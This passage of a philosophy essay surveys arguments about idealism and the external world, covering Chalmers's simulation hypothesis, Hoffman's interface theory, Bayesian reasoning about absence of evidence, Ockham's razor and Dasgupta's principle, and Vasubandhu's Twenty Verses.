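None of these three hypotheses, if true, would show that there are no tables. People who believe that God created the world do not conclude that it is unreal, and Descartes believed in both bodies and non-physical minds. If we discovered bits beneath the particles, we would probably react as we did to quantum mechanics, and say that we had learned something surprising about tables. Chalmers then argues that if all three hypotheses are true, and the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, we are in exactly the situation the simulation scenario describes.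 So if our tables are real under that combination, they are also real in the simulation scenario.

Many people reply that a simulation of a thing is not the thing itself. A simulated storm, for example, makes nobody wet. Chalmers agrees that this is often so. If the computer is in our world, the simulated storm is not one of our storms. But if we have always lived in the simulation, "storm" has always been our word for something the computer produces, and those storms do make us wet. He argues that what matters is whether the computation has enough detail and connects to our experience in the right way, not whether somebody built it as a simulation.

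In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers extends this approach to virtual reality in general, and argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. His 2018 paper gives a more formal argument for why simulated objects would count as physical for people who have always lived among them. It is based on structuralism, the view that physical claims are really claims about structure. When physicists say that something has mass, on this view, they mean that it has whatever property plays a certain role: it makes things hard to accelerate, makes them subject to gravity and causes certain experiences of heaviness. We can write a theory about mass as T(mass). Structuralists replace the word "mass" with a variable and say that the theory is equivalent to "there is some property φ such that T(φ)". They do the same for distance, charge and the rest. Chalmers then argues:

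1. Every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, its structural equivalent is true both there and in a full simulation of that world.
3. So if the physical claim is true in the ordinary world, it is also true in the full simulation.

"Positive" excludes claims such as "nothing exists beyond our universe", which would be false in a simulation. "Structure" has to include causes. In the 1920s, Max Newman and Rudolf Carnap noticed that if a theory describes only logical and mathematical structure, any world with the right number of things will satisfy it. Chalmers therefore requires the properties to be reasonably natural and to cause one another and our experiences in the right pattern. The Chaos Hypothesis fails this test because nothing in it causes our experiences.

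Chalmers also applies the argument to the demon and the lifelong dream, if the demon or the dreaming mind keeps track of a whole world in enough detail. Tables would then exist as part of a mind, as Berkeley said, but there might be nothing outside all minds. Chalmers accepts that this would threaten realism, the belief that the physical world exists independently of minds. If we are in a computer simulation, by contrast, tables exist outside our minds. So his argument protects the claim that there are tables in more cases than it protects realism.

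### Objections to Chalmers

Most resistance to Chalmers comes from beliefs about space. People feel that they know what it is for a table to be two metres away, and that this is more than the table having a property that plays a certain role in a theory. The numbers in a computer's memory are not at any such distance from one another. Jonathan Vogel argues that real space differs from its simulated counterpart even in structure, including in which facts about it are necessary. If a table is two metres from a chair, for example, the chair must be two metres from the table, but a programmer could presumably write a program that broke this rule.

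Chalmers replies that physics has already undermined the intuitive idea of space. In relativity, distances depend on the frame of reference, and some theories treat space as arising from something more basic. Even if those theories are true, we still say that some people are six feet tall. So our ordinary beliefs do not seem to require space to be as we intuitively picture it. If they did, Chalmers says, we would have good reason to think them false whether or not we are in a simulation. This would be a kind of denial, but it would rest on the physics of space, not on our ignorance of whether we are in a simulation.

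It is hard to say whether this reply works. We would go on using the word "feet" after such a discovery, but this may be because the word never required intuitive space, or because we would quietly give it a new meaning. The two sides disagree about whether a simulated world would contain tables and distances, but they agree that it would contain something.

Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, raises a different limitation by imagining a brain whose creators died out long ago, while their simulation runs on. The simulation contains nearly eight billion apparent people, but a program produces their words and gestures by, in effect, looking up responses in an enormous table. On Chalmers's view, the trains in this simulation are trains, because they run on tracks and carry passengers. But Helton argues that the apparent people have no minds, despite behaving as if they did.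 If the brain cannot rule this out, it cannot know that a friend is happy, and it also loses much of what it seemed to know about politics, religion and art. Chalmers does not claim to have answered scepticism about other minds. The lonely brain still has a computer outside it, so Helton's case threatens its knowledge of other minds more than its knowledge of an external world.

In *Chalmers v Chalmers*, Stoljar argues that structuralism is inconsistent with Chalmers's dualism about the mind. He describes this point as ad hominem. It would give Chalmers a reason to change one of his views, but would not show which one is wrong. Chalmers replies that the two views, as philosophers usually understand them, are not even in apparent tension.

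The simulation scenario can also support a kind of idealism. In *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, Eric Schwitzgebel uses it to explain how the spatial properties of things might depend on our minds, while physics cannot tell us what lies behind them. He argues only that this might be true, not that it is likely. A scenario can't establish more than that without a further reason to think we are in it.

### Hoffman's theory of perception

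The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman claims to have such a reason for his own scenario. He thinks evolution has given us perceptions that do not show the world as it is. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) compare perception to a computer desktop. Icons help people use the computer, but their colours, shapes and positions do not generally resemble anything in the software or hardware. Hoffman calls this account the interface theory of perception. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he writes that we must take our perceptions seriously, and so avoid cliffs and snakes, but must not take them literally. On his view, even space, time and physical objects belong to a species-specific guide to behaviour.

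Shermer (2015) retells one of the examples used to support the theory. Males of a certain beetle species look for females that are large, shiny, brown and dimpled. Some beer bottles have all these features, and males have kept mounting them until dying of heat or starvation or being killed by ants. Evidently the beetles' perception worked well enough for mating until people began throwing away bottles.

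Hoffman's main argument is a theorem that he and his colleagues published in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. The theorem assumes a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability and a payoff for the organism's fitness, meaning its reproductive success. Each state produces each percept with a certain probability. The organism has to choose between options, such as two patches of ground, based on the percept it gets from each.

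The theorem compares two strategies for choosing between options. An organism that follows the Truth strategy works out which state most probably caused each percept, and chooses the option whose most likely state has the higher payoff. An organism that follows the Fitness-only strategy chooses the option with the higher average payoff across all possible states. Suppose a red percept means a 60% chance of a state worth 5 points and a 40% chance of one worth nothing, while a green percept means a 60% chance of a state worth 4 points and a 40% chance of one worth 10. The Truth organism compares 5 with 4 and chooses red. But red is worth 3 points on average and green 6.4, so the Fitness-only organism chooses green and does better in the long run.

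Fitness-only can never do worse on average, because it always chooses the option with the higher average payoff. The theorem also shows that, with n possible percepts, the chance that it does strictly better is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. That minimum is 80% for 11 percepts and approaches 100% as the number of percepts grows.

Shermer asks how a more accurate perception of reality could fail to be adaptive. The red and green example gives one answer, but it depends heavily on how the theorem defines Truth, as a strategy that considers only the likeliest state. A perceiver who accurately represented the probability of every state, and then chose the higher average payoff, would choose exactly as Fitness-only does. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is often a bad policy, not that accurate perception is. Hoffman might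 answer that representing all those probabilities takes a lot of resources, and that evolution can simply attach a value to each percept. But then the argument depends on the resources accuracy requires, which vary between organisms. The 80% is also a share of all mathematically possible payoffs, and real animals do not face a random sample of these.

Many philosophers accept that evolution sometimes favours inaccurate perception. A contributor to a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as being 20 feet away, and survives because it runs sooner. The contributor also cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on actual inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help us tell things apart. But these cases presuppose a predator at a real distance, and it is a much larger step to say that there are no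 distances or objects outside perception.

The theorem does not justify that step either. Even if it shows that evolution selects perceptions for usefulness and not for truth, our perceptions of space might still be true. Mark, Marion and Hoffman themselves count strategies that perceive the world accurately as a subset of interface strategies. If evolution gives us no assurance that there is space outside perception, we may have to suspend judgement about it, but Hoffman says that our perceptions are not the truth.

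The theory may also undermine itself. Biologists learned about natural selection by observing animals, fossils and genes, and if these are only icons, it is unclear why we should trust a theory based on them. Hoffman can reply that the theorem is conditional and shows that if perception evolved to estimate the state of the world, it would lose to perception that did not. He can add that the theorem needs only the abstract mathematics of competing strategies. But to apply the mathematics to us, he needs reason to think our perception evolved in competition with other strategies, and the evidence for this comes from biology.

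### From the theorem to conscious agents

Hoffman also claims that reality consists entirely of conscious agents, a view he calls conscious realism. Each agent has experiences, decides what to do and acts on a world made up of other agents. On this view, when I see a table, a network of minds outside my own affects me. Conscious realism is therefore a form of idealism, but not of solipsism.

The theorem cannot show that there is no world outside the perceiver, because it assumes a world with states of its own, which produce percepts and determine payoffs. It also doesn't specify what those states are. They could be states of conscious agents, of a computer, or of a kind of matter we have never imagined, and the calculation would be the same.

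Hoffman reaches conscious realism through a further argument about the mind. If physical objects are icons, then so are brains, and an icon cannot produce consciousness. He adds that nobody has explained how a brain could produce it. He proposes that we instead take consciousness as basic and explain the physical world in terms of it. This hypothesis about what would best explain our experience has to compete with others. A materialist can say that whatever lies behind the brain icon produces consciousness but is not itself conscious.

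Hoffman's reasons for distrusting our ideas of space and objects may also apply to our ideas of minds. It is useful to treat other people and animals as having experiences and making decisions, so natural selection could have given us these ideas whether or not they fit the world. Hoffman can reply that each of us is directly aware of being conscious, and does not have to perceive it through an interface. That would be a good reason to believe that consciousness exists, but not a reason to believe that nothing else exists.

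## When does lack of evidence count against existence?

An argument from ignorance concludes that something does not exist because there is no evidence that it does. Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, find an example in the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, who argued that there is no self because there is no evidence for one. People use this form of argument every day, often rightly, though logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Classical Indian philosophers worked out rules for using it. Lack of evidence counts against a thing only to the extent that we would expect evidence if it existed. Someone who looks into a well-lit living room and sees no elephant can conclude that none is there, but they cannot so easily rule out a flea, which could be there unseen.

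### Elephants, fleas and fossils

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, makes this condition exact. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after looking = odds before looking × (probability of what we saw if the thing exists ÷ probability of what we saw if it does not)

Suppose a friend who owns a circus has tossed a coin to decide whether to leave an elephant in your living room. The odds of an elephant are 1 to 1. You look in and see none. If an elephant were there, you would have perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it, and if no elephant were there, you would be practically certain to see none. The new odds are 1 to 1,000, so the probability of an elephant has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%.

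Now suppose the coin decided whether to leave a flea. If the flea is there, you have a 95% chance of seeing nothing. So if you see nothing, the odds of a flea become 0.95 to 1, and its probability falls only from 50% to about 49%.

Failing to see a flea is still some evidence that there is none. If finding a flea would raise the probability that there is one, then looking and not finding one must lower it, because the probability before you look is a weighted average of the probabilities you would have after each result. So the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is not strictly true of a search that had some chance of success, though it is nearly true when that chance was small.

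Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, used fossils to examine the slogan. He relied on the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose biologists want to know whether two living species have a common ancestor. If they do, and evolution is gradual, intermediate animals must once have lived. If they do not, suppose the chance that such animals lived is one half. Few animals leave fossils, so suppose also that if intermediates lived, the chance of finding a fossil of one is 1%. The probability of finding one is then 1% if the species have a common ancestor and 0.5% if they do not, so a find doubles the odds of common ancestry. Finding none barely lowers the odds, since the corresponding probabilities are 99% and 99.5%.

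In another of Sober's examples, which comes from the physicist Arthur Eddington, every fish in a net is more than ten inches long. If the net cannot hold shorter fish, this is no evidence that the lake has none, because the catch would look the same however many short fish there were.

Some scientists argue that something did not exist because they found no evidence of it, even when they were unlikely to find any. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, defends this practice in geology because it gives researchers something further to investigate. If a region has no trace of an ancient sea, for instance, they can ask whether glaciers would have scraped the traces away. This seems a good reason to begin an inquiry, but the probability that the sea existed still depends on what the inquiry finds.

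### Why experience leaves the odds where they were

Worlds M and N seem exactly the same to the people in them, although only M contains matter. Suppose our experience is equally probable whether we live in M or N. The likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is then 1, so a realist who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of M keeps those odds, and an idealist who started with odds of 1 to 9 does too. Looking harder would not help either of them, because people in M have no reason to expect any experience that people in N would lack. The missing evidence therefore does not count against matter in the way that not seeing an elephant counts against there being one, since we would expect to see an elephant if it were there.

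But two hypotheses can both be consistent with our experience without making it equally probable. "There is no external world" covers many possibilities. In some of them a god gives people orderly experiences, and in others experience is uncaused and almost never orderly (the Chaos Hypothesis). Suppose someone gives realism a probability of one half and each of these alternatives a quarter. Suppose also that orderly experience has a probability of 80% if realism is true, 80% if there is such a god, and practically zero if the Chaos Hypothesis is true. Orderly experience then raises the odds of realism against denial from 1:1 to 2:1, entirely because it nearly eliminates the Chaos Hypothesis. The odds of realism against the god hypothesis stay at 2:1.

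This calculation therefore counts neither for nor against an idealism that gives a definite account of why experience is orderly. It does count against denying the external world without offering any account of that order.

### Stace's attack on realism

Stace (1934), in *The Refutation of Realism*, defined realism as the view that some things sometimes exist without any finite mind experiencing them. He argued that nobody has any reason to believe this. He chose the title in answer to G. E. Moore's *Refutation of Idealism* (1903). There Moore criticised an argument for idealism but disclaimed "the smallest tendency to prove that reality is not spiritual". Stace likewise allowed that unexperienced things might exist for all he knew, and claimed only that we ought not to believe in them.

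We can apply his reasoning to a letter in a closed drawer:

1. Nobody can perceive that the letter exists unperceived, since perceiving it would mean that it was no longer unperceived.
2. Nobody can infer this by induction, which extends what we have found in observed cases to unobserved ones. Nobody has ever observed a case of a thing existing unobserved.
3. Nobody can deduce it from what they have perceived. There is no contradiction in supposing that the letter stops existing when the drawer closes and starts again when it opens.
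4. So nobody has any reason to believe that the letter exists while the drawer is closed, and nobody ought to believe it.

Stace compared this belief with the belief that there is a unicorn on Mars. He thought that nobody can prove there isn't one, but that we ought not to believe there is one without any reason to.

Most of us deny that there are unicorns on Mars because we know that large animals need food and oxygen, and that Mars has very little of either. We have no similar reasons to deny that the letter exists. A better comparison would be with the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, on which we should suspend judgement.

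Stace's argument leaves us in the same position about the letter. Nobody can perceive that the letter has stopped existing while the drawer is closed, because that would require looking inside. Nobody has observed other things vanish when unobserved, and nobody can deduce that the letter has vanished. If the three steps remove every reason to believe the unperceived letter exists, they also remove every reason to deny it. The fact that everything anyone has experienced was being experienced at the time is no more evidence against unexperienced things than Eddington's catch is against short fish.

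Many idealists would not welcome Stace's argument. Berkeley thought that God perceives the letter when no human does, which makes him a realist by Stace's definition. Similar reasoning threatens belief in other minds. I have never felt someone else's headache, so I have no observed pattern of such headaches to extend to new cases. Someone who applies Stace's standard consistently may have to suspend judgement about other people's experiences.

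Realists usually reply that Stace leaves out inference to the best explanation. Physicists came to believe in electrons because electrons explained what happened in their instruments. A realist can argue in the same way that the letter stayed in the drawer all week, because that explains why I find it there on Monday and again on Friday, slightly yellower.

### Two versions of Ockham's razor

If experience cannot change the odds between M and N, our choice between them depends largely on the odds we start with. Fleig-Goldstein, in seminar notes on Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, explains that observation cannot justify "first priors", the probabilities we assign before making any empirical assumptions. The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler hypotheses higher first priors. This fits with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's report that philosophers widely presume simplicity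 to be a virtue in a theory. The best-known statement of this view is Ockham's razor, the rule that we should not multiply entities beyond necessity.

Idealists seem well placed to use this rule, because everyone in the debate accepts that there are experiences, and the realist adds matter. But Sober distinguishes two rules called Ockham's razor. The "razor of silence" requires us to leave anything unnecessary out of an explanation without denying that it exists, while the "razor of denial" requires us to say that it does not exist. Sober compares the difference to that between agnosticism and atheism.

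Probability theory directly supports the razor of silence. If you know that Ann is at a party, "Ann is there" is at least as probable as "Ann and Bob are there", because the longer claim can be false in more ways. The same is true of "Ann is there and Bob is not". That claim is more probable than "Ann and Bob are there" only if Bob is more likely to be absent than present, and you need some information about Bob to know that. Likewise, saying nothing about matter is safer than either asserting or denying that it exists. Anyone who denies that it exists has to explain why the simpler world is more probable.

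### How physics dropped the ether and absolute rest

Physicists seem to have used the razor of denial successfully. In the nineteenth century they thought that light waves must travel through a medium, as sound waves travel through air, and they supposed that this medium, the ether, filled all of space. If the Earth moves through the ether, light should travel at slightly different speeds relative to us in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference with an instrument sensitive enough to reveal it, and did not find it. Physicists had expected evidence, so its absence counted heavily against the ether as they then understood it.

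Hendrik Lorentz defended the existence of the ether by supposing that bodies moving through it shrink slightly in the direction of motion. He later added changes to the measurement of time. In 1905 Albert Einstein published special relativity, which does without the ether. Lorentz's finished theory gave the same predictions, so no measurement could favour one theory over the other. Most physicists came to prefer Einstein's, which derived the effects from two general principles. Lorentz had to suppose that the effects of motion through the ether always cancelled out, hiding the ether from every experiment.

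Absolute rest raises the same issue in a simpler form. Isaac Newton believed that bodies move or stay at rest in space itself, as well as in relation to one another. The speed and direction of a body's motion through space itself is its absolute velocity. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, asks what justifies physicists in concluding that, if Newton's laws were the whole truth about motion, there would be no such thing. He first shows that nobody could detect it:

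1. A detector of absolute rest would have to show one result, such as "at rest", for a resting body and a visibly different result for a moving one.
2. Suppose that in some world the detector examines a resting body and shows "at rest".
3. Imagine a second world exactly like it, except that everything is moving five miles an hour faster towards the north. The body is now moving, but all the distances between things are the same, including those between the marks on the screen. So the detector still shows "at rest".
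4. Newton's laws hold in the second world too, because they concern masses, distances and accelerations, and these have not changed. So no device that obeys Newton's laws can do what step 1 requires.

We need a further principle to conclude from this that absolute velocity is not real. Dasgupta proposes that, other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable structure. He calls a feature undetectable if it is physically impossible for it to affect our senses. Electrons are invisible to the naked eye, but they are detectable because they can move a dial. He argues that we should believe in a physical feature only if we have empirical evidence for it. We can have such evidence without detecting the feature if our best theory requires it, but we have none if an equally good theory does without it.

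The words "other things being equal" matter. Newton knew that absolute velocity was undetectable, but Dasgupta thinks he was still rational to believe in it. When a bucket of water spins, the water climbs the sides, even once it is turning with the bucket and so is at rest relative to it. Newton concluded that acceleration cannot be only a change in how bodies move relative to one another. The only alternative to absolute velocity he knew made all motion relative, and so could not explain the bucket. Later theorists described Galilean space-time, in which there is absolute acceleration but no absolute velocity. Only then could someone drop absolute velocity and still explain the bucket.

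Even this principle concerns what we should believe. Dasgupta accepts that what is real does not depend on our powers of perception. He says that creatures with better senses might reach better theories, but that this makes no difference to what we should believe.

In *Identifying Primitive Individuals*, Wörner (2024) doubts that the history of absolute velocity supports a general rule against undetectable things. He names a silver ring in his left hand "Lefty". An exactly similar ring would look the same and affect every instrument in the same way, so nothing could detect that the ring is Lefty and not the other one. Yet in an ordinary sense he knows which ring it is, because it is the only silver ring he owns and the one he wore yesterday. If he is right, our inability to distinguish two situations does not by itself show that we don't know which one we are in. A realist might say the same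 about M and N, though a sceptic would reply that Wörner's knowledge of the ring takes for granted that there are rings.

### Is matter like absolute rest?

An idealist can argue that matter is as undetectable as absolute velocity, because everyone's experience is the same in M, which has matter, and in N, which doesn't. But absolute velocity explains nothing in Dasgupta's first world, so we can get to his second by changing everything's absolute velocity and leaving the rest alone. We can't get from M to N just by removing matter, because matter causes people's experiences in M. We also have to add something else to produce them, such as a god, or accept that nothing does. So the idealist is proposing a different explanation, not just removing an idle part of the realist's.

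If there are material tables, they affect our senses constantly, so they are detectable in Dasgupta's sense. But we cannot detect that the things affecting us are material and not mental. By Dasgupta's principle, an idealist who wants us to stop positing this material nature must have a theory that does without it and is about as good in other respects. Dasgupta makes the same demand of certain philosophers of physics who say that there are no things, only structure. He thinks that until they present a worked-out theory without things, they are like someone who rejected absolute velocity in Newton's day with nothing to put in its place.

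Dasgupta also discusses an example from David Baker, another philosopher of physics, who imagined two kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, that behave differently only in certain conditions. We cannot detect that something is an Aon outside those conditions, because detecting it requires creating them. It would be silly to conclude that Aons stop being Aons when the conditions end. Dasgupta therefore restricts his principle to undetectable features that we cannot define in terms of detectable ones. "Being an Aon outside the conditions" combines two things that we can detect in other circumstances. "Being a letter that nobody is looking at" seems to be the same sort of combination, so the principle gives no reason to deny that the letter in the drawer exists.

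Berkeley would grant that letters are detectable but say they consist of ideas. The realist still has to defend existence outside all minds, which does not seem to be a combination of detectable features. So the principle might still count against such existence if Berkeley's theory is otherwise as good as the realist's.

### Russell's cat

Bertrand Russell thought the realist had the better explanation of our experience. In "The Existence of Matter", the second chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he admits that nobody can strictly prove that anything exists beyond their own mind and its experiences. He grants that it is logically possible that all of life is a dream, but he finds no reason to believe it and considers it a less simple account than the ordinary one.

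Russell's main example is a cat that appears in one part of the room and a little later in another. If the cat exists all the time, it walked across. If it is only a set of sense-data, his term for the colours, sounds and other items we are directly aware of, then it did not exist while nobody was looking and came into existence again in a new place. The cat also gets hungry between meals. If it does not exist while nobody is looking, it is odd that its appetite grows as fast then as when someone is watching. Russell adds that a set of sense-data, such as patches of colour, cannot be hungry at all.

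Russell avoids using other people as witnesses. Ten people at a dinner table may describe the tablecloth in similar ways, but I know about the other nine only through how they look and sound to me, so if I doubt the tablecloth, I should doubt them too. His example of the cat avoids this difficulty because one person's experience is enough to set up the problem. He concludes only that we may keep our belief in external things, because we hold it before we have any argument and it simplifies our account of experience. Dreams still leave a slight doubt.

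The argument works well against the Chaos Hypothesis, but a computer or a demon that kept track of an imaginary cat would also explain the order. Vogel uses his contrast between real and simulated space to argue that the ordinary explanation is still simpler. Two solid bodies cannot be in the same place, and Vogel thinks this follows from what it is to be a body in space. A computer represents places by numbers, and two simulated bodies could have the same numbers, so the program needs an extra rule to keep them apart.

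This is ingenious, but it may give the realist only a small advantage, or none. One extra rule is not much in a theory of everything we experience. And the realist may need an extra rule as well, because modern physicists think the nature of space is not enough to explain why solid things keep one another out. They explain it partly by a law that electrons obey but particles of light do not.

### Other explanations of order

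Berkeley held that God causes our perceptions according to fixed rules and keeps track of the cat when no human can see it, so we would have seen it crossing the room if we had looked. He also denied that matter explains anything. In a passage from his *Principles* that Kellner and Taber quote, he says that even believers in matter admit they cannot understand "in what manner body can act upon spirit". He thought that if nobody can say how a body produces an experience, we lose nothing by leaving bodies out of the explanation.

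But realists can say a great deal about how the cat reaches the other side of the room, how light reflects from its fur and what happens in the eye and brain. They find the last step, from brain to experience, hard to explain. Berkeley's account has a similar gap, since he cannot say how God's willing something produces an experience in me. He thought we understood this better because we know from our own case what it is to will something and to call up images at will. This helps us somewhat to understand how a mind might produce its own ideas, but much less to understand how it might produce ideas in another mind.

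Counting the kinds of thing each side believes in does not decide between them. Berkeley needs only minds and ideas, fewer kinds of thing than Descartes needed, but a materialist who thinks minds are physical can claim to need only one. Berkeley's God, who can keep track of every cat, star and atom, is also not obviously a simple thing to add.

An idealist could do without God and say that there are simply laws of experience. John Stuart Mill described matter as a "permanent possibility of sensation". On his view, saying that there is a table in an empty room means roughly that anyone who went in would have certain sensations. Such laws are hard to state without mentioning the physical things they are supposed to replace. "Anyone who went in" refers to a room and a body, and whether the person would see the table depends on the light and the state of their eyes. Nobody has produced a set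 of laws that connects experiences only to other experiences and predicts them as well as physics and physiology do. By Dasgupta's standard, this version of idealism does not yet offer an alternative theory.

### Counting laws instead of things

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that simplicity depends on the number and complexity of a theory's laws, not on how many things obey them. When astronomers discovered that faint smudges in the sky were galaxies, they added billions of stars to their picture of the universe. If Ockham's razor were a rule against large numbers of objects, it would have counted against this discovery. But the new stars obeyed the same laws as the old ones, so the astronomers' theory of the universe was hardly more complicated.

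To make the idea precise, he measures a theory by the length of the shortest computer program or message that states it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, halves the theory's starting probability, so a theory that takes 100 bits to state starts at around 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Adding another billion galaxies that follow the same equations doesn't lower that probability, unless the theory has to specify where each particle is to make its predictions.

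Yudkowsky applies this to a particle of light sent into empty space. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry it so far away that it can never affect us again, so nobody could then detect whether it still existed. But the laws of physics that we have tested imply that it does, and we would have to add an exception to them to say that it vanishes. He calls the distant particle an "implied invisible", because we believe in it only as a consequence of laws for which we have evidence. An undetectable monster that eats the particle would be an "additional invisible", because we would have to add a separate belief in it. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he makes the same point about a spaceship that has travelled too far away for any signal from it to reach us. He holds that the claim that the spaceship still exists is true, though nobody here can test it. This conflicts with verificationism,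 which would make the claim meaningless.

This is a good answer to Stace. We can test laws about paper and ink on things we observe, so we do not need to have observed an unobserved letter. Suppose adding "except when nobody is looking" would make those laws 20 bits longer. The version without the exception then starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour. Both versions predict the same experience, so by Bayes's rule the odds stay the same.

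It is much less clear whether the argument also works against Berkeley. He did not think that letters vanish when humans look away, and he could accept every equation in physics as a description of how God orders our ideas. A program that calculates a particle's path does not specify whether the particle is made of matter or is an idea in a mind. To compare realism with this kind of idealism, we would have to know how many bits it takes to add "and all this exists outside any mind" or "and all this exists in the mind of God". Those numbers depend on the language we use to write the theories. If the language has a short word for "mind" but needs a long definition for "matter", the idealist's theory will be shorter. In another language, the realist's will be. Neither side can claim to have the simpler theory without first defending a choice of language.

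## Did Buddhist idealists argue from lack of evidence to denial?

The Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu argued that there is no self because there is no evidence for one, and he may have argued against matter in the same way. He probably lived in India between about 350 and 430, and he wrote some of the main works of the Yogacara school, which taught that the world is "mere cognition". His *Twenty Verses*, a short poem with his own prose commentary, became the school's best-known defence of this teaching. Later Buddhists and their Hindu critics understood the school to deny that anything exists outside consciousness. Some modern scholars think the *Twenty Verses* doesn't go that far, and recommends only that we not assume material things exist.

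### How the *Twenty Verses* proceeds

Vasubandhu begins by quoting a scripture according to which the whole world is mere mind. He explains that "mere" is meant to rule out objects, and gives the example of someone with an eye disease, probably what we call floaters, who sees hairs that are not there. This proves very little by itself, since some experiences could lack an object even if others have one. Kellner and Taber think that the example introduces the thesis and that the real argument comes later.

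An opponent then points to four features of ordinary experience that external objects seem to explain:

- We see a particular mountain only in a certain place.
- We see it there only at certain times.
- Everyone present sees it, whereas only the person with the eye disease sees the hairs.
- Real food relieves hunger, and food in a dream does not.

Vasubandhu replies that dreams also have places and times. Finnigan (2017), in *Buddhist Idealism*, gives the example of dreaming of a blue wren, where the blue stays on its feathers as it flits about. Dreams can also have effects, as when an erotic dream ends in ejaculation. Finnigan thinks this reply begs the question, although an opponent who simply assumes that drinking water changes something outside the mind also begs it.

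Dreams are a weaker example of shared experience, because people do not usually have the same dream. So Vasubandhu turns to beings that his Buddhist opponents already believed in. Hungry ghosts, who are suffering for similar misdeeds in past lives, all see rivers of pus and excrement. Experience in the hells has all four features, because everyone reborn there sees the same terrible guardians at certain places and times, and the guardians hurt them.

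Some Buddhists thought the guardians were living beings. Vasubandhu answers that they can't be, because they do not feel the pain that everyone reborn in hell must feel. The Sarvastivada school held instead that the victims' past deeds cause matter to take the form of guardians and make threatening gestures. But these Buddhists also believed that deeds leave traces in the mind of the person who did them. Vasubandhu asks why such a trace would have to produce an experience by first producing matter somewhere else, when it could produce the experience directly.

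This is a good reply to an opponent who believes in karma and the hells. Other readers can treat the hells as an imaginary case in which many minds share an orderly experience without any matter, much like world N. Either way, as Finnigan points out, the replies show only that the objections do not disprove Vasubandhu's view. He still needs a reason to think that our world is like the hells.

### The case against atoms

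The opponent next appeals to scripture, arguing that the Buddha must have thought that objects of the senses exist because he often spoke of the senses and their objects, such as the eye and visible form. Vasubandhu answers that the Buddha spoke this way to help his listeners understand that a person has no lasting self. To show that the Buddha cannot have meant it literally, Vasubandhu argues in verses 11 to 15 that a material object of perception is impossible. It would have to be a single whole, a number of separate atoms, or a cluster of atoms, and he rejects all three.

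The Vaisheshika school, a Hindu school of natural philosophy, believed that a whole exists in addition to its parts. Vasubandhu replies that nobody perceives a whole apart from its parts. He adds that if the ground were truly one thing, "there would be no gradual motion" (trans. Silk 2016, *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)*). A single step would cross all of it, since it would have no parts to cross one after another. He also argues that nobody perceives atoms individually.

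Clusters are harder to dismiss, and his argument against them became famous. Suppose an atom is surrounded by six others, one on each of four sides, one above and one below. If it meets each of them at a different place, it has six parts, but an atom is supposed to have none. If it meets them all at the same place, all seven are in that place, and the cluster is no larger than one atom. A heap of any number of atoms would be equally small. An atom with no sides also could not be lit on one side and dark on the other, so it is hard to see how things made of atoms could cast shadows.

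If this argument succeeds, the idea of material objects is contradictory, so we can deny that they exist without any premise about what people know. But Vasubandhu's list of possibilities may be incomplete. A realist could say that matter is infinitely divisible, or that the smallest bodies have a size and a shape but cannot be split. Particles could also form a solid body by holding one another at a distance. The argument also concerns only things that take up space, so it would not rule out something outside all minds that had no size or position.

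Vasubandhu does not seem to have thought that arguing against the possibility of objects settled the question. His opponent immediately objects that perception is the strongest source of knowledge, and that we perceive objects. If Vasubandhu had already shown that objects are impossible, he could have just said so. Instead he explains why perception is not evidence for them. The thought "I perceived this" comes only after the perception is over, and people have the same thought in dreams. Remembering a tree shows at most that we once seemed to see a tree.

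### The dispute over what he proved

Several scholars have denied that Vasubandhu meant to prove that there are no material things. As Kellner and Taber report, Richard Hayes followed Bruce Hall in reading "mere cognition" as advice to suspend judgement. Hall's version of the advice is "Stop at the bare percept; no need to posit an entity behind it." On this reading, Vasubandhu shows that we can describe and explain our experience without mentioning matter, and does not say whether matter exists.

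Claus Oetke took Vasubandhu's thesis in verses 11 to 15 to be that no material things are objects of our experience, and pointed out that this does not imply that there are no material things. Similarly, if I have never seen a giant squid, it does not follow that there are none. To reach the denial, Vasubandhu would also need the premise that everything non-mental is an object of our experience, and he never says this.

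Ethan Mills defended a similar reading in *External-World Skepticism in Classical India* (2017), taking Vasubandhu to be making a claim about what we directly experience, not about what exists. Mills withdrew part of this in *Vasubandhu's Twenty Verses and Comparative Philosophy, Part One* (2023), on the Indian Philosophy Blog. Sonam Kachru's book *Other Lives* had persuaded Mills that it was a mistake to give Vasubandhu a modern Western theory about the direct objects of perception. But Mills still doubts that Vasubandhu was trying to settle the case for idealism, because Vasubandhu ends by saying that he has done what he can and that only Buddhas know the whole truth. *The Epistemological Significance of the Concluding Verse in Vasubandhu's Viṃśikā* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from Vasubandhu's remark that mere cognition is beyond the reach of reasoning. On this account, the argument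 in verses 11 to 15 is valid, but Vasubandhu does not guarantee that its premises are true.

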